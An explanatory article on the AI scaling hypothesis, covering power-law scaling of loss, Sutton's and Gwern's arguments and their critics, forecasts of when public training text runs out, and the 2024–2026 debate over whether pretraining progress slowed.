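# The scaling hypothesis and the debate over whether AI scaling trends will continue

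## What Sutton and Gwern argued, and the power law behind it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that training ever larger simple neural networks on more data with more compute is enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence. The idea is old among neural-network researchers, but outsiders first had to take it seriously in 2020. That year OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest neural network ever trained, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that its results supported the idea. A year earlier, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew a related lesson from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson*. The two essays make different arguments, though people often cite them as if they made the same one.

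The debate is confusing partly because people use "scaling" for three different claims: that a model's prediction error keeps falling as compute grows, that lower error brings new abilities, and that the inputs to training can keep growing. Any one of these could be true even if the other two were false.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. People don't have to label the data, because the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and do tasks.

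Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 nats (using natural logarithms), which is equivalent to 3.32 bits (using base-two logarithms).

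Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it as six operations per token for each parameter, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers at the time usually measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

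### The power law and its arithmetic

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how loss changes with scale in transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's proportions had little effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

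GPT-3 was a test of whether the line would stay straight. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of up to 175 billion parameters, added six very small ones, and plotted loss against compute. The trend ran on for two more orders of magnitude with, at most, a slight departure. The fitted line is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss in nats per token and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Putting in GPT-3's 3,640 gives 1.73.

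The small exponent carries most of the meaning. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90, a cut of roughly 10%. To halve the loss one needs 2^(1/0.048) times the compute, which is about 1.9 million. Each tenfold step also buys a smaller absolute gain than the last:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Loss from the fit (nats per token) | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
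| 1× | 1.73 | |
| 10× | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| 100× | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 1,000× | 1.24 | 0.15 |

So a straight line on the usual chart, which has logarithmic axes, shows steeply diminishing returns. Whether those returns are worthwhile depends on how much a model's abilities improve when its loss falls by a tenth of a nat, which the formula does not predict.

The formula also cannot hold forever. Under it, loss approaches zero as compute grows, but zero loss would require predicting every word perfectly, and language has some unpredictability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a more careful form, L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where the second term shrinks with more compute but L∞ remains. It treats any such law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes give different slopes.

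Kaplan and colleagues knew their curves had to level off, and they also found that their equations contradicted each other at large scale. They calculated that the most efficient way to use extra compute was to put most of it into bigger models, so that training data grew only as about the 0.26 power of compute. With data growing that slowly, their law for the lowest loss achievable on a given amount of data predicts that loss falls as roughly C^(−0.03), where C is compute. Their compute law predicts a faster fall, C^(−0.05), so it eventually gives a loss lower than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that 1.7 might be near the true unpredictability of language.

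GPT-3 came out four months later. It used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute and reached a loss of 1.73 nats, which is very close to the predicted breaking point, given the error bars. The straight line in the GPT-3 paper is good evidence that the law held until around that point, but no evidence about whether it continues beyond it.

### Sutton's argument from history

Sutton's argument relies instead on the premise that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades and will keep falling. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But over a span only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

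Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, and also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves (self-play). In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes gave way to neural networks that learn their own features.

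Sutton therefore advises researchers to prefer search and learning, the two kinds of methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, and to stop building their own ideas about space, objects or other agents into AI systems.

Sutton argues that general methods beat knowledge-heavy ones as compute gets cheaper. He gives no exponent, forecasts no date, and doesn't mention language models. His claim could be entirely right even if no present architecture reaches general intelligence, because the general method that does may not exist yet. Sutton also grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because researchers give time and loyalty to one, which leaves less for the other.

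The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly argues that the human contribution has moved rather than disappeared. People designed convolutional networks, the leading example from computer vision, to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the frame. People also choose the architecture, design the training regime and label the examples. Networks perform worse when people leave something out. Brooks cites one that read a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, an error no person makes, since people know stop signs are red. He adds that a child may need a handful of examples where a network needs millions, that chips are improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He concludes that we should count everything a solution requires, including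 human ingenuity.

The point about convolution is sound, and Sutton partly concedes it by listing convolution among the few notions modern vision networks keep. But it has weakened since, because by 2020 Gwern could cite image models that used the same transformer design as the text models, had much less built-in knowledge of pictures, and competed with the best specialised ones. The point about cost is harder to dismiss, because it affects whether the inputs can keep growing. Sutton's argument depends on compute getting cheaper. A laboratory can also get more compute by spending more money, but spending has limits that Sutton's history does not address.

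In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They can use enormous amounts of computation to learn, which he counts in their favor. But they learn from human writing, the internet is finite (whether text will actually run out is a separate question), and he expects reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. He calls synthetic data, meaning training text that models produce, "just a big mistake". He argues that a program that generates data describes a small world, while the real one is vastly more complex than any simulator. Javed, his former student, adds that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good, so the bottleneck remains human. The interviewer reasonably replied that the loss curve can show which data are good, and that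 some self-driving companies trained mostly in simulation. Javed responded that engineers had to build and repair those simulators.

Sutton's deeper complaint is that a language model's parameters stop changing once training ends, whereas he thinks an intelligent system learns all the time. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Jin Yezi (2026) reports his disappointment that the industry spent years on human data after the Go programs had shown what learning from simulated experience could do. Sutton has a stake in the matter because he and Javed founded Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, and he was raising money for it when he spoke to Yicai. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks had once cited in arguing against him.

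### Gwern's argument from GPT-3

Gwern makes the absolute claim that Sutton avoids. Under Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a scalable architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, general intelligence is made of parts, much as a brain is, and researchers must invent a scalable algorithm for each one. Most of what Sutton wrote in 2019 is compatible with either version.

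The argument for the strong version of the scaling hypothesis begins with the scaling curve. Gwern had expected returns to fall off by around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that size with no visible change in the curve's slope.

GPT-3's lower loss came with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt with no change to the model's parameters. No one had built a component for this ability, and it depended sharply on size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%, to 86.4%. Gwern calls the ability unpredicted, which is a little strong, because the OpenAI team had seen traces of it in GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and trained GPT-3 partly to find out whether it would grow. The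 team also reported that in-context learning did not help much on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The most original part of Gwern's argument explains why predicting text should lead to reasoning at all. Gwern follows an imaginary model as its loss falls, using illustrative figures in bits per character. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common takes it to about 5, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny while the skills behind them become large, which Gwern summarizes as "the last bits are deepest." A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses at random. Remembering that someone in a story died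 ten sentences ago gains far less. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and reasons that whatever separates a model from that level must consist of things it does not yet understand.

Gwern writes that his own argument had never convinced him before GPT-3, because it resembles proofs that some algorithm is universally intelligent provided one has a computer bigger than the universe. The signal for reasoning might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists. Models might also have to be absurdly large, the architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or the model might keep learning surface facts forever. GPT-3 persuaded him because scaling had apparently worked. He answers "I don't know" to the question of what abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who did.

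### How much loss bought how much ability

The argument therefore depends on one comparison, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Gwern's figures for it mix two units. He writes that GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 and that GPT-3 halved it to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-two logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10 (perplexity is, roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between). The 1.73 comes from the fitted formula, which is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the fall is about a quarter. This is still approximate, because GPT-2's loss is for held-out pages from its own web collection and GPT-3's is for a mixture made up mostly of filtered web crawl.

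The correction strengthens his argument. He asked what another 30% might bring, given how much the first 50% had brought. If the first step was really 25%, then the 28% that the formula predicts for a thousandfold increase in compute is slightly bigger than the step that had impressed him.

Gwern's human benchmark is even more doubtful. In a footnote he guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person and, "irresponsibly", extrapolates the curve to human level at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or some $10 trillion at 2020 prices. But Kaplan and colleagues report about 4.3 characters per token in their web text. At that rate GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, already below the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. The comparison is only rough, because the texts differ and estimates of human performance are imprecise (the range he quotes from Claude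 Shannon, the founder of information theory, is 0.6 to 1.3). Still, GPT-3 was plainly not near human level at thinking, so if it was anywhere near human level at guessing the next word, human-level loss is a poor marker for human-level ability. A model can make up for weak logic by doing better on names, facts and spelling, and the missing skills may appear only at a lower loss than Gwern supposed.

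In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) also questioned the link between loss and ability. He accepted that loss will keep falling, perhaps all the way to its floor, and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities. But he rejected the claim that loss scaling makes models smarter fast enough to matter. If the abilities people care about all depend on the last small reduction in loss before the floor, every scaling law could hold and little would happen for many orders of magnitude.

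As evidence, nostalgebraist cited the GPT-3 paper. On most of the paper's tasks, GPT-3, prompted with examples, did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either prompting badly understated GPT-3's abilities, or the added size had helped little. Larger models also get better at inferring which task a prompt calls for, and an observer can mistake that for getting better at the task itself. In the post, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would become more reliable at what models already did well but would not gain new strengths, and that they would achieve little in abstract reasoning.

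That forecast failed, since the models of 2026 do difficult mathematics and long programming jobs. But much of this ability comes from post-training, so it doesn't show that lower pretraining loss alone would have been enough. The logical gap that nostalgebraist identified remains, even though the author had already disowned parts of the post when it appeared.

Gwern made more checkable predictions two years after GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he wrote that the curves had still not bent and listed what he expected by 2024. He later graded many of the predictions himself, so the grades may be generous. He counts his forecast that deep learning would take over the analysis of tabular data as largely right, and notes that the music generators he predicted arrived. He considers his most important miss to be the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity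 to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and they rushed to do so. Robustness to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, remained unproven at scale. He expected learning that continues after training, which Sutton finds missing, to come naturally with size; he later noted that research supports this but nobody uses it in practice. Most of the predictions concern products, companies and fields of application. Hardly any specify what a model could do after a given fall in loss, the question he had left open in 2020.

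## Will training data run out?

One of the three claims that people call scaling is that inputs can keep growing. This claim is easiest to doubt for text, because a company can buy more chips but can't buy another internet's worth of writing. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues forecast when training sets would catch up with the supply of text. They estimated how much text people have produced and projected how fast training sets would grow. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

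They estimated the supply by combining five rough estimates, based on things like the size of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and the number of people online. The result was between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, growing by about 7% a year. They separately estimated that there were only about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, meaning text that had passed some filter for usefulness, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and popular web pages. The largest training set at the time already had 2 trillion words.

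For the demand, they made two projections. One continued the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other started from the compute that developers were likely to have and worked out how much data a run of that size should use. Their summary of the paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives these median years for exhaustion, with 90% intervals:

| Type of data | From the historical trend | From projected compute |
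|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The forecasters reached these dates by assuming that nobody would learn to use data more efficiently, an assumption they called unrealistic. When they polled some of their own team, the average estimate was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040.

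In June 2024 the same six researchers published a new version of *Will we run out of data?* with a later date. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

Two findings by other researchers explain most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than books and papers do, and because web pages are so plentiful, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold from 10 trillion tokens. Models also turned out to benefit from training on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five, bringing it to 100 to 250 trillion. The forecast therefore moved by four years in twenty months mainly because researchers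 had learned to use existing text better, with little contribution from newly found text.

### How much text a model needs

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into bigger models. Under that advice, compute would have to grow about 350 billion times before training data grew a thousandfold, so running out of text would have been a remote concern. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that parameters and data should each grow as the square root of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model they trained to test it, a thousandfold increase in data takes only a millionfold increase in compute.

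At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the compute is

6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Villalobos and colleagues put the crossing point of their two curves higher, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, because they place it at about 400 trillion tokens and compute rises with the square of the token count.

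The largest known training runs are well short of this. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The New York Times has since put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026). The run in the example is 27 times as large as that. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs only about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. But Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a 27-fold increase takes about two years.

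Many developers don't follow the rule, and this brings the limit nearer. The rule gets the best model out of a given amount of training compute, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. It can therefore make sense to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule advises, a practice known as overtraining. If a developer raises the ratio of tokens to parameters by some factor, the largest run that a fixed stock of text can feed shrinks by the same factor:

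| Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the rule | Parameters that 300 trillion tokens suit | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1× | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 100 | 5× | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| 200 | 10× | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 600 | 30× | 500 billion | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2,000 | 100× | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 |

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was overtrained by about 10×. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes the ratio of 600 from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a run about the size of GPT-6 Astra's would already use the whole stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by 5× would exhaust the stock by 2027, and overtraining by 100× would exhaust it by 2025. Under some assumptions about demand, 100× could be the most profitable choice.

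How much data a model needs also depends on its architecture. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters on each token, and they seem to need more text per active parameter. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 120 to 240 tokens per active parameter. Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. They would then have enough data for a leading model in 2026, which would need 160 trillion tokens, but not for one in 2027, which would need 350 trillion. These estimates rest on guesses about data centers and model designs, but they show that a little overtraining is enough to move the date when data runs out to 2027.

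### Reading the same text again

One response is to train on the same text more than once, with each pass through the data called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh text, but that returns diminish after that. The 300 trillion figure already includes the gain from repetition, so that gain can't be counted again. If repetition accounts for a factor of two to five, the supply of unique text is only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

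*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether that factor is right. Chai and Xiong trained small models repeatedly on the same text and asked how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Suppose a model reads a billion tokens four times and reaches the same loss as it would have on three billion fresh tokens. Only the first billion were fresh, so the three billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as two billion more fresh tokens would have, and each was worth two-thirds of a fresh token.

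In their main experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of a repeat then fell, reaching one half after a number of epochs given by

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. That is about five epochs at the Chinchilla ratio and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Five epochs at half value make a text worth three times its length, and ten make it worth five and a half times. The allowance of two to five therefore looks reasonable, and overtrained models, which need the most text, also get the most out of repeating it.

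However, the models in these experiments had between 23 million and 361 million parameters, and larger models may tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong held the unique text fixed and made the model bigger, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. They also predict that, for a fixed text, any compute beyond some point makes the loss worse, whether it goes into a bigger model or more epochs.

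### Choosing the text better

Filtering is the second way around a shortage of text, and it has already worked once, producing the fivefold increase in the 2024 forecast. But filtering discards text. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer short of text has to choose between repeating the best pages many times and accepting worse ones.

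Mohri and colleagues tested training without any filter. They took random samples of Common Crawl, filtered each sample in standard ways, and trained models of many sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions for as long as it helped. With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. But on the smallest sample, it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the data. Large models even gained from web pages with their words shuffled into random order, presumably because a page that mentions both France and Paris still links the two. The researchers suggest that small models lack the capacity to keep bad data separate from good, as a big enough model can. They expect fluent but false text to do real harm, but found little of it in a brief search of Common Crawl.

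They extrapolate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool of web text would beat training on one standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. This is encouraging in the long run but doesn't help much with the data limit, because 10^30 FLOP is about 37 times the compute of the run that would use up 300 trillion tokens.

Looser filters may help sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), adding slightly worse pages to the top 1% consistently beat repeating the top 1%. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German, where models trained repeatedly on a dense, carefully filtered set stayed ahead of models trained on new but random text, well beyond four epochs. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The German study compared excellent pages with random ones, and it scored models of around a billion parameters or fewer on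 benchmarks, conditions in which Mohri and colleagues would also expect filtering to help.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates how much improvements in training text have contributed to progress so far. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took an openly published model recipe, starting with GPT-2's, and a public dataset. They then trained recipes from some years on datasets from others, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because loss can't be used to compare models trained on different texts, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the highest compute level, the newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

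The result is about the quality of text more than the amount. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 dataset had 9 billion. Patel and Han give several reasons why it may not carry over to models trained with a hundred million times more compute:

- Small models have little capacity, so what goes into them matters a great deal, while a large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if much of it is poor.
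- Heavy filtering leaves so little text that a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, and overtraining makes this worse.
- Much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible at all, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment with small models can't register that benefit.

If data drove most of the gains in pretraining, the limit on text matters more than it appears from the token count, because people can only improve their selection from a fixed collection so many times. Patel and Han raise this possibility, but say they have no active reason to think progress is stalling.

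### Other data and synthetic data

A lot of text isn't public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, which could bring the total raw stock to about 3 quadrillion. Using this text would violate users' privacy on a vast scale, and rival companies own different parts of it. It would also delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows exponentially. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed under the Chinchilla rule grows about 2.2-fold, so doubling the stock would delay the shortage by ten months, and multiplying it by ten would delay it by less than three years.

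They conclude that existing images and video are not enough to prevent a shortage either. Scientific data such as genomes exist in far greater volume, but it isn't clear how much a language model would learn from them. AI developers could in principle also pay people to write. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

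Synthetic data is not in short supply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The main objection to training on synthetic data is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). A model's output is only a sample of what it could produce. Something that appears once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of a million, in which case a model trained on that sample cannot learn it. Over several generations of models, the rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform and less realistic.

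This is a good argument against training models only on one another's output, but developers don't have to do that. Later experiments found that keeping human text in the mixture or making the synthetic text more varied reduces the problem. The argument is weaker still where something other than the model can check the output, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a proof. Discarding the failures then adds information that the model did not have. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone.

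Ordinary prose has no comparable check, and Sutton's complaint that generated data describe too small a world applies most strongly to it. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Patel and Han note that laboratories were clearly using it widely by 2026. Patel and Han did not test whether it can replace new human text in pretraining, which they call a crucial question.

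### The forecast in late 2026

The date by which the 2022 forecast expected high-quality text to run out has passed, and training runs kept growing. A revised forecast had already replaced it in 2024, and the range of dates given there has only just begun. Compute has grown roughly as the 2024 forecast assumed, so its projected dates are still 2028 for models that follow the Chinchilla rule and 2027 or earlier for overtrained ones. Leading laboratories rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't tell whether one has already used all the public text it considers worth having.

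Some languages will hit the limit first. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. More money is also going into data, as Villalobos and colleagues predicted would happen once text became scarce. In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported that Snorkel AI, which sells training data built with experts' help, had tripled in value within a year to more than $3.5 billion. But specialist datasets are tiny compared with the web, so they improve the quality of training data more than they increase its quantity.

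Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. The forecast is milder. A developer who has used all the text can still train a bigger model on it. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could improve models as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in compute would, before the gains level off. At the recent rate of growth, that is nearly three more years of progress, though achieving it would take much more than a hundred times the compute.

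## Did pretraining slow down in 2024?

In November 2024, three news organisations reported that bigger models were disappointing the companies that built them. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at coding. Reuters described delays and disappointing results at several laboratories. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's largest Claude 3.5 model beat its predecessor by less than the company had expected given the model's size and cost. One suggested cause was a shortage of good new text, although the largest training sets were still well short of all public text.

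Much of the story's authority came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist during the GPT years, who told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s were the age of scaling and the field was now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". His remark that there is only one internet came a month later, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He published no data with either statement. He had also left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, a company working on an alternative to the usual way of scaling.

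The people who denied the reports also had a stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected scaling to continue but said that nobody could be sure. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, told its investors that pretraining scaling was intact, though he called it an empirical law rather than a physical one. Google's Sundar Pichai came closest to agreeing with the reports, saying that the low-hanging fruit was gone and the hill was getting steeper.

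### What "slowdown" could mean

Both sides could be right, because people used "slowdown" for three different situations. Loss might have stopped following the curve predicted by scaling laws as compute grew, loss might have followed the curve while users noticed little improvement, or the larger models might have been better, but not by enough to justify their cost. Only the first would contradict a scaling law. The employees who spoke to reporters mostly complained about quality, delays and expense, which scaling laws do not predict.

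OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, who had since left, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), compared it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a much smaller model that reinforcement learning had taught to reason at length before answering:

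| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

These are large gains over GPT-4o, especially in factual knowledge, but a small reasoning model did even better on science and mathematics at a fraction of the price. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer interface that July. Its poor reception therefore had a lot to do with its price and with the arrival of reasoning models, which offered some of the same improvements for less money.

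In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the scaling laws had always implied extremely poor returns. If he is right, GPT-4.5 could disappoint even if the scaling laws still held, because spending ten times as much on training should reduce a model's loss by only about a tenth. The paradox is that AI had nevertheless improved remarkably quickly.

The usual reply, from Gwern, is that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Neither side had much evidence in early 2025, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their models' losses.

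### OpenAI publishes its losses

That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining progress since GPT-3.5. He gives log-perplexity, which is another name for loss, for a series of base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The middle column converts each loss into the probability that the model gave to the correct token, as a geometric average:

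| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Probability of the correct token | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

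Code is more regular than prose, so these losses are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73 on web text.

Loss fell by 0.23 nats, or 23%, from GPT-3.5 to the newer model. That drop separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solves research problems, which on its face strongly supports the reply to Ord. Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He expects further abilities that change the field to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which.

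However, OpenAI also learned to train models to reason during this period, so the fall in loss doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the chart came out, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern's answer to that question in 2020 was "I don't know", and it is still an open question.

How impressive the fall in loss is also depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach given that some text is unpredictable. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code would remove about half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about a quarter if it were 0.30. Nobody knows the floor, and Pachocki considers this one of the measure's weaknesses.

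### Flat, then steep

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the chart. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because 13 points are few for estimating two slopes and the date of the break. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

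Progress was also more uneven than the slow early slope suggests. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the break, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. That leaves almost no improvement for the three years after GPT-4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the individual points the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. The exception is GPT-4.5, which did about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

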